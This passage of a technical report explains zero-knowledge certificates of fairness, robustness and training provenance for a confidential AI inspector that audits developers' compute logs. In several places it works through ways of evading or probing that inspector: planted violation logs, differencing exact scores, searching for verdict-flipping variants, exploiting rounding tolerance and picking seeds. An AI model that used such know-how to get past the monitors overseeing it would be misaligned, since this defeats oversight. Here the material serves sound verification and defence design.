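A test before deployment can't show how the model treats the people who actually use it. Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, therefore propose certificates based on the data that a provider receives in use. Their system, OATH, has three phases:

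1. The provider commits to a model and proves that it is fair on a calibration dataset, which the provider may choose itself.
2. Clients send their queries and get ordinary answers without a proof, which takes about a quarter of a second. Each client also sends the auditor a hash of the query and the answer.
3. The provider commits to its records of all the queries and proves that the groups' rates of positive answers are close enough. It then proves, for a random sample from each group, that the committed model gave the recorded answer and that the record matches the client's hash.

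Checking a sample works because a provider who wants to change the gap between two groups by ε must falsify at least a share ε/2 of one group's records. If the auditor checks ν records from each group, the provider escapes detection with a probability of at most (1 − ε/2)^ν. With 3,800 records per group, or 7,600 in all, that probability is at most about five in a billion for a shift of one percentage point and 0.9% for a shift of a quarter of a point. For a simple statistical model, the final audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop.

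OATH's sampling saves work for a service with millions of clients. An inspector that gives a few thousand verdicts a year has fewer than 3,800 per developer, so the operator would have to prove all of them. The developers could still use the hashes to check that the operator hadn't altered their logs. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows which alarms on live logs are false until someone investigates them. Until then, live data show only how often each developer gets a "violation" verdict, and a high rate may reflect real violations.

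#### Certificates without test data

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses no test data. It calculates an upper limit on the fairness gap from the model's weights and summary statistics about the groups, then proves in zero knowledge that the calculation is correct. For a network with 47 million parameters, this took 343 seconds on one core of a laptop processor.

The simplest case is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose there is one feature with a weight of 2, the two groups' averages differ by 0.1, and no value is more than 0.5 from its group's average. The difference in averages contributes 0.25 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the limit, and the spread contributes 2 × 0.25 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, for a total of 0.55. Almost all of it comes from the spread because the method has to allow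 for the worst arrangement of values within each group.

In a deep network, this slack grows from layer to layer. On a German credit dataset, one small network had a true gap of 0.087, but the calculated limit was 2,022. A difference between two rates can never exceed 1, so this limit guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the numbers as scores for comparing models of the same design, because fairer models got lower scores in their tests. The developers could perhaps learn from these scores that version 3 looks fairer than version 2, but clause (f) requires a limit on the gap itself. FairZK also handles only simple networks, which excludes language models.

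### What the tests reveal

The developers learn something about version 2 from each test result, even when the proof hides the weights perfectly. A pass or fail gives them one bit, the exact number of false alarms among 3,000 logs can give them more than 11 bits, and a full list of verdicts can give them up to 3,000. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor learns the exact score. The operator would do better to keep the score inside its commitment and prove only that it lies in the accepted range.

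Exact scores are especially risky when the developers can run several tests. If two challenge sets differ in a single log and the second score is one higher, the developers know version 2's verdict on that log. With enough such pairs, they could learn its verdict on any draft log they chose.

The rule of no false alarms also leaks information. If version 2 passes, everyone knows that it answered "no violation" on all 3,000 logs, so hiding the individual verdicts achieves nothing. This is fairly harmless if the logs really are compliant, but a developer could slip in the log of a real violation, written to escape notice. If version 2 then passes, the developer knows that it missed the violation. Allowing ten false alarms makes the developer less certain, and drawing the logs at random from large pools makes it unlikely that the planted log is in the test at all.

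A failed test also reveals that version 2 raised a false alarm on at least one of the logs. Luck and colleagues' full zero-knowledge guarantee holds only if an honest model almost never fails, but a good version passes this test only 41% of the time.

Keeping the challenge set secret is harder. The operator has to run version 2 on the logs, so after one test it knows them all and could train version 3 to do well on them. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses test data after the provider has learned a substantial part of it. Monthly updates would require 36,000 new compliant logs a year for clause (b) alone. That is several times as many as the inspector reads in its normal work, and the logs it has already read don't count as new. The developers would have to hold back real logs for testing or write artificial ones, which may not resemble the logs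 that version 2 will inspect.

The operator can test several candidate versions on the same set of logs by committing to all of them before the developers reveal the logs. The test then has to be stricter, because the operator will deploy whichever candidate passes. With ten candidates, about 5,300 clean logs leave less than a 5% chance that any bad one passes.

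## PANDA: proving a property for every input in a region

Clause (d) requires that trivial changes to a log not flip the verdict, and a test on a sample can't establish that. Suppose the operator proves that version 2 keeps its verdict on 3,000 randomly chosen variants of a log. By the same arithmetic as for false alarms, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the variants flip the verdict. But a log with 40 possible independent harmless edits has 1.1 trillion variants, so a billion of them could still flip it. A developer who wants to hide a violation needs only one such variant, and could search for it using version 1, which version 2 may closely resemble.

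In *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, Han (2025) proposes proofs that rely on verifiable randomness, meaning random numbers that a verifier can check the prover didn't choose. A probabilistic guarantee is useful against accidental changes, but clause (d) also has to hold against deliberate ones.

A model is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives every variant within a distance ε of x₀ the same verdict as x₀. Under one common measure of distance, all the numbers in the input may change at once, each by up to ε. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving local robustness without revealing a model's weights. The paper's example is a hospital's risk model, which shouldn't change its prediction because of a typo or a synonym in a patient's list of symptoms.

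### Why an exact check takes too long

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A ReLU neuron is therefore either off or on, and for any combination of off and on neurons, the network is one linear formula. The difficulty is that a network with 300 ReLU neurons can have up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) note in *Abstract Neural Networks* that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, which means a fast general method would also solve every problem in NP quickly. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an exact checker, can take several hours to find the smallest change to a single input that flips the output of a network with just 300 neurons.

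To disprove robustness, the operator only needs to show one altered log that gets a different verdict, and anyone with the weights can check this quickly. No known kind of evidence for robustness is as easy to check and exists for every robust network.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

CROWN, the algorithm that Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced, gains speed by being less exact. It calculates limits that the network's output can't cross, though they may be looser than necessary.

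For example, a tiny inspector might read two numbers from a log, compute the score f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and output "violation" if the score exceeds 0.7. For the log (1, 0.5), the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The developers want to know whether the verdict stays "violation" if each number changes by up to 0.1, with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The score must then lie between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, which doesn't rule out a score below 0.7. But this range is wider than the true range, because the smallest sum requires x₁ = 0.9 and the largest difference requires x₁ = 1.1, and x₁ can't be both.

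CROWN avoids the contradiction by keeping x₁ and x₂ in the formula until the end. Both neurons are on, so the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. This certifies that every log in the region gets the verdict "violation".

The calculation is harder when a neuron can be either on or off. Around the log (1, 1), the difference runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and no single line matches ReLU over that range. CROWN therefore encloses ReLU between two lines. The upper one joins its values at the ends of the range, 0 and 0.2, which gives 0.5z + 0.1 for an input z. The lower one passes through zero with a slope of 0 or 1. Since the score subtracts this neuron, a lower limit on the score needs the upper line:

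f(x) ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1

The right-hand side is smallest when both numbers are 0.9, which gives 1.7. The true minimum is 1.8, so CROWN can't certify that the score always exceeds 1.75, even though it does. Treating the neuron's on and off states as separate cases would give exactly 1.8, but each additional undecided neuron can double the number of cases.

In a deeper network, CROWN works forward one layer at a time. For each layer it traces the formula back to the log:

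1. It writes the input of each neuron in the layer as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
2. It replaces each of those outputs with a line. For an upper limit, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative.
3. It substitutes the previous layer's own weighted sums and repeats the replacement until only the log's numbers remain.
4. It finds the largest value of the resulting linear formula by setting each number to the top of its range if its weight is positive and to the bottom if its weight is negative.

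CROWN computes lower limits the same way, with the lines swapped. The two limits give the range of each neuron's input, and CROWN uses that range to choose the lines for that layer before it moves to the next layer.

The work CROWN does on a network with m layers of n neurons grows in proportion to m²n³, which is far slower than exponential growth. Doubling the width of the layers multiplies the work by eight. CROWN handled networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

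The regions it certifies can be very small, however. CROWN finds the largest distance it can certify by trying different distances. For a seven-layer network that classifies small colour photographs, the largest certified distance averaged 0.0017 per pixel value. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, neighbouring levels are 0.0039 apart, so a region of the average size contains no other picture that an ordinary image file could store.

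### Checking the limits without repeating the search

With PANDA, the operator runs CROWN outside the proof. The operator then commits to the weights, the lines, the ranges and the intermediate formulas, and proves in zero knowledge that they are consistent with each other. The proof doesn't need to show how the lines were chosen, because any lines that stay on the correct side of their functions give valid limits. Choosing them can involve a search, and proving a complete run of CROWN would add each step of that search to the proof.

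*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* also separates finding a certificate from checking it, but its certificate is public. PANDA's certificate has to stay secret because the lines and ranges depend on the weights. The verifier sees only the log, the permitted distance, the network's architecture and the claim. Zhong and colleagues suggest padding the network with dummy layers and weights to hide its exact dimensions.

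The checks for ReLU are simple. The operator proves that the upper line equals ReLU at both ends of the range. ReLU's graph bends only upward, so a line that joins two of its points can't pass below it between them. The operator also proves that the lower line passes through zero and that its slope a satisfies a(a − 1) = 0, which is true only when a is 0 or 1.

#### Four points on a curve

Some networks instead use smooth, S-shaped functions such as tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. To prove that a line lies above such a curve across a whole range, PANDA checks both ends of the range and any points within it where the line and the curve have the same slope. The gap between the line and the curve is always smallest at one of these points, whereas the curve could cross the line between points chosen arbitrarily. Four checks are enough, because an S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more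 than two points, one on each side of zero.

For example, suppose a neuron's input runs from −2 to 2 and the operator proposes an upper line with a slope of 0.5. Tanh has a slope of 0.5 at about −0.88 and 0.88.

| Input z | tanh(z) | 0.5z + 0.1 | 0.5z + 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.70 |
| −0.88 | −0.71 | −0.34 | −0.14 |
| 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

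The line 0.5z + 0.1 is above the curve at both ends but below it at z = 0.88, so it isn't a valid upper limit. The line 0.5z + 0.3 is above the curve at all four points, so it is above the curve everywhere from −2 to 2.

A point of equal slope doesn't matter if it lies outside the neuron's range, but disclosing which points are outside would reveal something about the range and therefore about the weights. PANDA avoids this by using a condition that has the same form in every case. Let u be the top of the range and z₂ the positive point of equal slope. The operator proves that u − z₂, multiplied by the height of the line above the curve at z₂, isn't negative. If z₂ is below u, the line can't be below the curve there. If z₂ is above u, the line can't be above the curve there. This is stricter than necessary, but Zhong and colleagues prove that the lines CROWN chooses always satisfy the condition.

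### What PANDA's measurements cover

Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA on one processor core. These are some of their average results, with the time that CROWN takes when nothing has to stay secret:

| Task | Layers × neurons per hidden layer | Function | Proving | Checking | Proof size | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 × 20 | ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.00013 s |
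| Handwritten digits | 3 × 1,024 | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.22 s |
| Handwritten digits | 4 × 1,024 | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| Handwritten digits | 4 × 1,024 | tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |
| Medical queries | 2 × 128 | ReLU | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 0.00013 s |

PANDA takes under six minutes to prove a claim about the four-layer networks, which have 2.9 million parameters. On networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, proving takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN. The ratio is much higher for tiny networks because even the smallest proof takes about 20 seconds. Lookup tables account for most of the proving time.

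Zhong and colleagues measured an implementation that used non-zero-knowledge variants of the cryptographic protocols. They estimate that hiding the weights would multiply the proving time by only a small constant. They also warn against using the released code to protect a confidential model, so an operator couldn't yet run it on version 2 and publish the proofs.

The tests included only claims that CROWN had already certified. For the digit networks, these covered at least 93 of every 100 images. CROWN certified a smaller share of the text claims, 54 of 100 about the medical queries and only three of 100 about a classifier that distinguishes human writers from bots. The uncertified claims may have been false, or they may have been true but CROWN's limits were too wide to certify them. CROWN's result doesn't show which, so a missing certificate isn't evidence that version 2 breaks clause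 (d).

### FairProof and individual fairness

An earlier system, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), certified much smaller networks. It proves individual fairness, which means that similar people get the same decision whatever their gender, nationality or other sensitive attributes. It treats this as a robustness problem by leaving the sensitive attributes out when it measures the distance between two people's data. For each possible value of those attributes, FairProof calculates how far the other data can move before the decision changes. The smallest of these distances is the certificate.

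The developers could treat the developer's name as the sensitive attribute. With eight developers, the operator would need eight robustness calculations for each log. The certificate would show that changing the name and slightly changing the other fields at the same time can't flip the verdict. That covers only part of clause (f).

ReLU neurons divide the space of possible inputs into flat-sided cells, one for each combination of off and on neurons, and FairProof searches these cells. It starts in the cell that contains the input and moves outward through the nearest side, then the next nearest, until it reaches a side where the decision changes. To simplify the proof, FairProof measures the distance to the whole plane that contains a side. This distance is never longer than the distance to the side itself, so the certificate may understate the model's fairness but can't overstate it.

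The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two small hidden layers, which had eight and two neurons in the largest network. For a dataset of German loan applications, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 KB. The proof also reveals how many sides the search examined, which depends on the secret weights.

Zhong and colleagues compared PANDA with FairProof after rewriting a part of FairProof that its developers had not released. On a network with about 100 parameters, FairProof took 66 seconds and PANDA took 35, but FairProof's proof was much smaller, at 19 KB compared with 4 MB. On the smallest digit network, FairProof ran for more than an hour in four of five tests and ran out of memory in the fifth, with more than 512 GB in use. PANDA's largest networks have over 10,000 times as many parameters as FairProof's.

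### Rounding and Azkaban

PANDA works with a quantised model, and the rounding shifts its limits. Zhong and colleagues compared these limits with the ones CROWN computes in ordinary arithmetic. The average difference reached 6.3% for one of the tanh networks and 12.6% for the FairProof network, for which they used 8 bits per number instead of 14. PANDA still certified every claim that CROWN had certified.

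In these tests, rounding didn't stop PANDA from proving any claim that CROWN had certified. Rounding could also make a false claim pass, which is more serious, and a test limited to claims that CROWN had certified couldn't reveal that. In the two-number example, the true minimum score around (1, 0.5) is 0.8. If rounding raised the calculated limit by 6% to about 0.85, the claim that the score exceeds 0.7 would still be correct, but the operator could also prove the false claim that it exceeds 0.82. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that an accepted proof guarantees robustness, even for the integer model.

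Azkaban, another 2026 system, deals with this problem. According to Zhong and colleagues, it combines a different bounding method, DeepZono, with an interval analysis that provably prevents rounding from making the result unsound. They say that PANDA is faster and produces substantially smaller proofs, and suggest that it could adopt the same kind of analysis.

An inspector's developers have reason to prefer Azkaban's guarantee. They could ask a PANDA operator to prove each claim with a margin for rounding errors, but the measured differences come from models that nobody designed to cheat. An operator might be able to choose weights that make the errors unusually large.

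### Hiding the log from the operator

In PANDA, the log is part of the public statement. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureCROWN, in which the owner of an input and the owner of a model run CROWN jointly without showing each other their data. SecureCROWN takes 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection, and gives the same results as ordinary CROWN.

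According to Zhong and colleagues, SecureCROWN assumes that the model's owner follows the protocol, and outsiders can't check the result. SecureCROWN would help a developer who trusted the operator to be honest but didn't want to show it the log. But the inspector's operator reads the logs anyway, and the developers want protection against a dishonest operator.

### Choosing the regions

A local robustness proof covers only a region around the log the parties chose, so proofs for 3,000 logs would not cover any log outside those 3,000 regions. Generating them for PANDA's largest ReLU network would take about 188 hours on one core, and the developers would have to download 51 GB of proofs and spend eight hours checking them.

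Robustness isn't desirable everywhere either. If a log records 99.9% of the computation that triggers the duty to report, a small increase should change the verdict. Any inspector that gives both verdicts must switch between them somewhere, so the developers should choose logs for the robustness proofs that are clearly on one side of the limit. An inspector that always answers "no violation" is perfectly robust, so the developers still need the tests on known violations.

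If the operator proves that every log within a certain distance of a compliant one gets "no violation", the certificate also shows developers how far they can alter that log without being caught. FairProof's certificates would reveal more, since they state the distance itself. The parties can limit what developers learn by agreeing on one small distance in advance and certifying only a sample of logs.

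#### Trivial changes to a text

Defining a region by distance works well for logs made of measurements. If a power meter is accurate to 1%, the parties can require that errors of up to 1% in the readings never change the verdict. For text, it is hard to find a measure of distance that reflects differences in meaning. Changing "10^25 operations" to "10^26 operations" alters one character but multiplies the reported computation by ten, while rewriting "5 December 2026" as "2026-12-05" alters most of the characters and keeps the meaning. Measuring distance between the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens doesn't solve this, because two logs with similar lists can still report different facts.

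The parties could instead agree on a list of harmless replacements and represent each by a switch, with 0 for the original wording and 1 for the new one. If the replacements leave the number of tokens unchanged, the 40 switches become the inputs of an extra linear layer in front of the network. All 1.1 trillion combinations then lie within 0.5 of the point where every switch is at 0.5, so a single certificate could cover them. But the limits must also allow for switch values between 0 and 1, which match no real log, and this makes a certificate harder to get.

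#### The gap to language models

Llama 4 Maverick, the model in FlashProve's tests, has about 138,000 times as many parameters as PANDA's largest network. If PANDA's four-layer network were widened to that size, the n³ formula implies about 51 million times as much work, or more than 360 years on one core. More cores would reduce the time, but PANDA handles only feed-forward networks, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. When a language model compares tokens, it also multiplies together values that depend on the input, and PANDA has no check for that step.

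The limits also tend to widen with every layer. For digit networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average distance that CROWN could certify fell from 0.026 with three layers to 0.010 with four, although the deeper network may actually have been less robust.

For now, an operator could prove clause (d) only for a small inspector that reads a fixed set of numbers. The operator could use a language model to extract the numbers from each log and a small network to judge them. It would then need a proof of inference for the language model and a PANDA proof of robustness for the network. A change of wording could still make the language model extract the wrong numbers, and the PANDA proof wouldn't cover that.

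### Detection and monotonicity

PANDA can prove any claim that a weighted sum of the network's outputs stays below a limit throughout a region. The region can be larger than the neighbourhood of one log. For example, the operator could try to prove that version 2 outputs "violation" for every log in which the reported computation is two to three times the permitted amount and the other fields are within their normal ranges. Unlike a proof of local robustness, this proof would rule out an inspector that never outputs "violation".

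Larger regions make the limits wider, so the operator might have to divide the region and prove each part separately. Halving the range of each of ten fields gives 1,024 parts. At 226 seconds each, proving them all takes about 64 hours on one core.

Another useful property is monotonicity, which for an inspector could mean that reporting more computation never lowers the suspicion score. Suppose x₂ in the two-number example is the reported computation. Raising x₂ can't lower ReLU(x₁ + x₂) or raise ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so it never lowers the score f. This holds for every possible log, so there is no need to choose a point or a distance.

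The reason is the signs of the weights. The number x₂ reaches the score through two neurons. The weights are 1 and 1 along one path and −1 and −1 along the other, so their product is positive on both. Likewise, in a larger network with activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU or tanh, reporting more computation can't lower the score if the product of the weights is never negative along any path from the reported computation to the score.

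An operator could build version 2 this way by making all the weights on those paths zero or positive. It would then prove in zero knowledge that each committed weight on those paths isn't negative, which takes one range check per weight and doesn't require CROWN. The proof would hold for all logs until the next update. But the restriction limits what the network can learn, so the operator would have to test whether version 2 still catches violations.

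A network can be monotone without meeting this condition. To prove monotonicity for a region, the operator could treat two copies of the network as one large network, give the second copy a higher figure for computation, and bound the difference between their scores. When the two figures are almost equal, the true difference is close to zero, and any slack in the lines pushes the lower limit below zero. The operator might then prove only that the score never falls by more than some small amount.

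If the inspector is monotone, a developer can't turn "violation" into "no violation" by adding computation to its report, but it can still lower its score by reporting less computation than it used.

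## Kaizen, VeriLoRA and proofs of how an update was trained

Clause (e) allows the operator to train version 2 only on agreed data. No test of version 2's verdicts can show that the operator complied, because a model trained on a stolen log may give the same answers as one trained without it. The operator has to prove how version 2 was trained, which score proofs such as zkLLMPoT don't cover.

### What a proof of training asserts

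In VFT, the system described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the trainer publishes three things before it starts:

- a fingerprint of the starting weights;
- a commitment to the dataset;
- a fingerprint of a manifest, which fixes the training procedure, including the measure of error, the size of each adjustment and the way of drawing examples.

After training, the trainer publishes a fingerprint of the final weights. It then proves that a chain of training steps leads from the starting weights to the final ones, and that every step followed the manifest and used only examples from the committed dataset. The examples and all the weights in between stay secret.

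If training starts from version 1, the developers can compute the fingerprint of the starting weights themselves. The operator would have to replace VFT's plain fingerprint of the final weights with a hiding commitment, because developers could use a plain fingerprint to test guesses about version 2.

### One training step

Suppose a tiny inspector has the weights 0.5 and −0.4. It reads the numbers 2 and 1 from a training log with the label 1, for "violation". One step then has three stages:

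1. In the forward pass, the model computes its score, 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.6. The error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.
2. The backward pass works out how the loss, here half the squared error, changes with each weight. These slopes are the error times the inputs, −0.8 and −0.4, and together they are called the gradient.
3. The weight update moves each weight against its slope. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58 and −0.4 + 0.04 = −0.36.

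With the new weights, the score is 0.8, which is closer to the label. A proof of the step covers all three calculations, so if an operator claimed that the new first weight was 0.6, the proof would fail at the third calculation.

In a language model, the stages are mostly matrix products, which sumcheck can handle, and nonlinear functions and their derivatives, which need lookup tables. Many training procedures also keep running averages of past gradients. VFT commits to these averages at each step so that an operator can't alter them between steps.

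Proof systems for large models reduce the work by covering the training of only an adapter. The usual method, LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the thin matrices can have 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The forward pass still runs through the whole model, but the proof has to cover updates to only 0.4% as many weights.

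### From single steps to a whole run

Each step's proof contains the fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. If one proof leads from fingerprint A to fingerprint B and the next from B to C, the two steps together lead from A to C. The developers could check every proof in the chain, but this would be a lot of work for a long run.

Folding avoids this. Checking a proof is a computation, so the operator can prove that it has checked two neighbouring proofs and that the fingerprint in the middle matches. The new proof leads from A to C and replaces the other two. Merging proofs in pairs can reduce 10,000 of them to one in 14 rounds. In VFT's tests, this took under nine minutes on four GPUs. The final proof was 4.1 MB, and a laptop checked it in 0.18 seconds.

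Proofs of training for neural networks date from about 2023. *zkDL* (2023) proves training steps while hiding the data and the weights. According to an abstract posted by the cryptologists' association IACR (2023), proving each step takes less than a minute for a network with 200 million parameters. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Kaizen carries forward a proof of all the earlier steps at each new step. It needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

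Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, extended such proofs to adapters for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their system is now called VeriLoRA. Xia and colleagues later ran it themselves on texts of 2,048 tokens. The last column of this table simply multiplies the time per step by 1,000:

| System | Model | Proving time per step | Time for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
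| zkDL | 0.2 billion parameters | Under 1 minute | Under 17 hours |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes | About 250 hours |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion, adapters only | 122 to 249 s | 34 to 69 hours |
| VeriLoRA, run by Xia and colleagues | 7 and 13 billion, adapters only | 253 and 327 s | 70 and 91 hours |
| VFT | Size not reported, adapters only | 16.8 to 31.2 s | 4.7 to 8.7 hours |

Proving an update of 1,000 steps with VeriLoRA would therefore take 34 to 69 hours on one A100 and cost about $100 to $210 at $3 per GPU-hour. These figures exclude the commitments, which take another 156 to 554 seconds. Liao and colleagues say the commitments cover intermediate results, which change at every step. If the operator had to redo them all at every step, the total would be 77 to 223 hours.

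The tests also used only one training example per step, so 1,000 steps cover at most 1,000 logs, and the adapters changed only one kind of matrix in each layer. VeriLoRA doesn't fold its proofs either, so each step's proof must be checked separately. In the runs by Xia and colleagues, checking one step on 2,048 tokens took 40 to 47 seconds, so a developer would need 11 to 13 hours to check all 1,000 steps.

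VFT looks much faster than VeriLoRA, but their times are hard to compare without knowing the size of VFT's model. VFT also used two to four GPUs.

#### Training in integers

An operator can quantise a finished model and then prove its verdicts. A proof of training is less flexible, because every rounding difference affects the next step and therefore the final weights. With VeriLoRA or VFT, the operator has to train version 2 in the proof's arithmetic from the beginning. As a result, VFT's models had 2% to 3% higher perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than after ordinary training.

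Because VFT uses approximations, it accepts each new weight that falls within a set tolerance. Rounding errors mostly cancel out, but a dishonest operator could use the full tolerance in the same direction at every step. With a tolerance of 0.0001, for example, the operator could move a weight by 0.1 over 1,000 steps. The developers should therefore also ask for a limit on the total deviation.

### Training a frontier model from scratch

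Training a large model from scratch changes every weight and takes far more steps than an update. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate that proving such a run with existing methods would multiply its cost about 500,000 times. Their own proposal, from June 2026, aims to add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training. It does so by committing to everything but proving only a sample:

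1. Before the run, the trainer commits to the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During the run, the trainer's GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. A device belonging to the auditor hashes the traffic between machines. Without this independent record, a trainer could invent consistent commitments for a run that never took place.
3. The auditor picks steps at random. The trainer reloads the weights for each of them, repeats the step and proves that samples of its arithmetic match the commitments.

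The proofs would cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed, so the trainer wouldn't have to switch to integers.

Nobody has built the whole system, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report measurements of some parts. Making training exactly repeatable slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight GPUs, and a simple version of the hashing program added 1.6% to 3.3%. The total of 2% to 10% assumes a faster hashing program and leaves out the computation needed for the proofs. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems, including matching the recorded network traffic to the trainer's calculations. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which many frontier models use.

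Sampling is also risky for a chain of steps, because a single false step could replace all the weights. An auditor who checks a random 1% of the steps has a 99% chance of missing it. For a run of millions of steps, the parties would need a check on every step that takes little compute, such as a proved limit on how far the weights can move. An operator who trains an adapter for 1,000 steps can feasibly prove them all.

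### Proving which data went in

VeriLoRA's protocol proves that each training step was computed correctly, but not where the training example came from. VFT covers both, so it is the closest fit to clause (e).

It hashes every record in the pool together with its label, source, licence and the program that prepared it. These hashes form the bottom row of a Merkle tree, and the trainer publishes the root. To prove that a training example belongs to the pool, the operator shows in zero knowledge that it knows a record and a series of neighbouring hashes that lead up to that root. For a pool of 200,000 records, the series has 18 hashes. The same proof covers the training step, so the operator can't present an approved record and then train on a different one.

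Hiding which examples the operator drew added about 6% to proving time in VFT's tests. A program trained to guess from the proofs whether a particular example was in a batch did no better than chance.

The developers would inspect the pool and sign its root before training begins. They could also agree on quotas, which VFT enforces by proving that the number of examples from each category stays below a ceiling. Suppose there are eight developers and none may supply more than 13% of the training examples. Seven of them can then supply at most 91%, so the remaining one must supply at least 9%. The ceilings therefore prevent the operator from ignoring any developer's logs, which gives some support to clause (f).

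#### Proving that a record was left out

If the developers can read the whole pool, they can check that a particular log isn't in it. The membership proofs then establish that version 2's training didn't use that log. Proving exclusion is harder when the list of forbidden records is secret.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) considers a bank that suspects a company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank can't publish the records to prove its case, so it commits to them in a tree with 128 levels, which has a place for every possible 128-bit code. A record's code determines its place, and nearly all the places are empty. Proving that a record isn't in the bank's set means proving that its place is empty, which reveals nothing else about the bank's records. Sharma's protocol makes this check for every record the company trained on.

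Each check adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds. For 200,000 training records, that comes to 4 GB and 15 minutes. A developer could use the same method to show that none of its confidential logs were used to train version 2, without revealing those logs to the others.

Sharma implemented this only for linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than a language model. The protocol also uses separate commitments for the training proof and the membership checks, and it assumes, but does not prove, that both contain the same data. A dishonest trainer might therefore be able to pass the membership checks with clean records while training on stolen ones. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

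As with the secret picture list, an exclusion proof covers only exact copies, so a stolen log with an added space no longer counts as forbidden. A list of approved records is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because altering a forbidden record doesn't put it on the approved list.

### Choices the operator still has

Training uses random numbers, for instance to order the examples, and a trainer who chooses the seed can influence the result without breaking any rule. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, trained 1,000 models on the same data with different seeds. Each model would have a valid proof of training, but by picking among them, a trainer could reverse up to 13.4% of the predictions that a reference model had made with some confidence.

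The operator and the developers can choose the seed by a joint coin toss. The operator then proves in zero knowledge that it used the resulting seed, rather than opening its commitment. This keeps the seed secret from the developers, so they can't repeat the training and obtain version 2. One toss serves all the developers. The agreement should also limit how often the operator may restart with a new toss, since otherwise it could effectively choose the seed by discarding runs whose results it didn't like.

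#### Proving that the result is close to the optimum

Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring the training steps and proving instead that the final weights are close to optimal for the agreed data and loss.

Their method works when the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. The slope there is zero, so a small slope means the lowest point is near. For example, let the loss for a single weight w be ½(2w − 4)² + ½w². The first term measures the error on a training example, and the second penalizes large weights. The slope is 5w − 8, so the best weight is 1.6. If training ends at w = 1.62, the slope is 0.1.

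The prover can limit how far a weight is from the best weight without finding the best weight. When the penalty is ½λw², the distance is at most the slope divided by λ. Here λ is 1, so the limit is 0.1, while the true distance is 0.02. With many weights, the length of the gradient replaces the slope. The proof covers one gradient calculation over the dataset, however many steps the training took. In tests on logistic regression and another simple type of model, this made the statement to be proved up to 246 times smaller than with a proof of every step.

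An earlier program, Otti, also uses the gradient at a solution to prove that the solution is optimal. According to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), it can do so in less than 100 milliseconds.

A language model's loss has many low points and flat places, so a small gradient doesn't show that its weights are near the best ones. Tan and colleagues note that researchers have found bowl-shaped versions of the training problem for some neural networks, but their own tests don't include any. The method would suit an inspector in which a fixed language model extracts numbers from the log and a logistic regression judges them. If an update retrained only the logistic regression, the operator could prove that the result was close to the optimum without needing a jointly chosen seed.

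### Protecting the logs used in training

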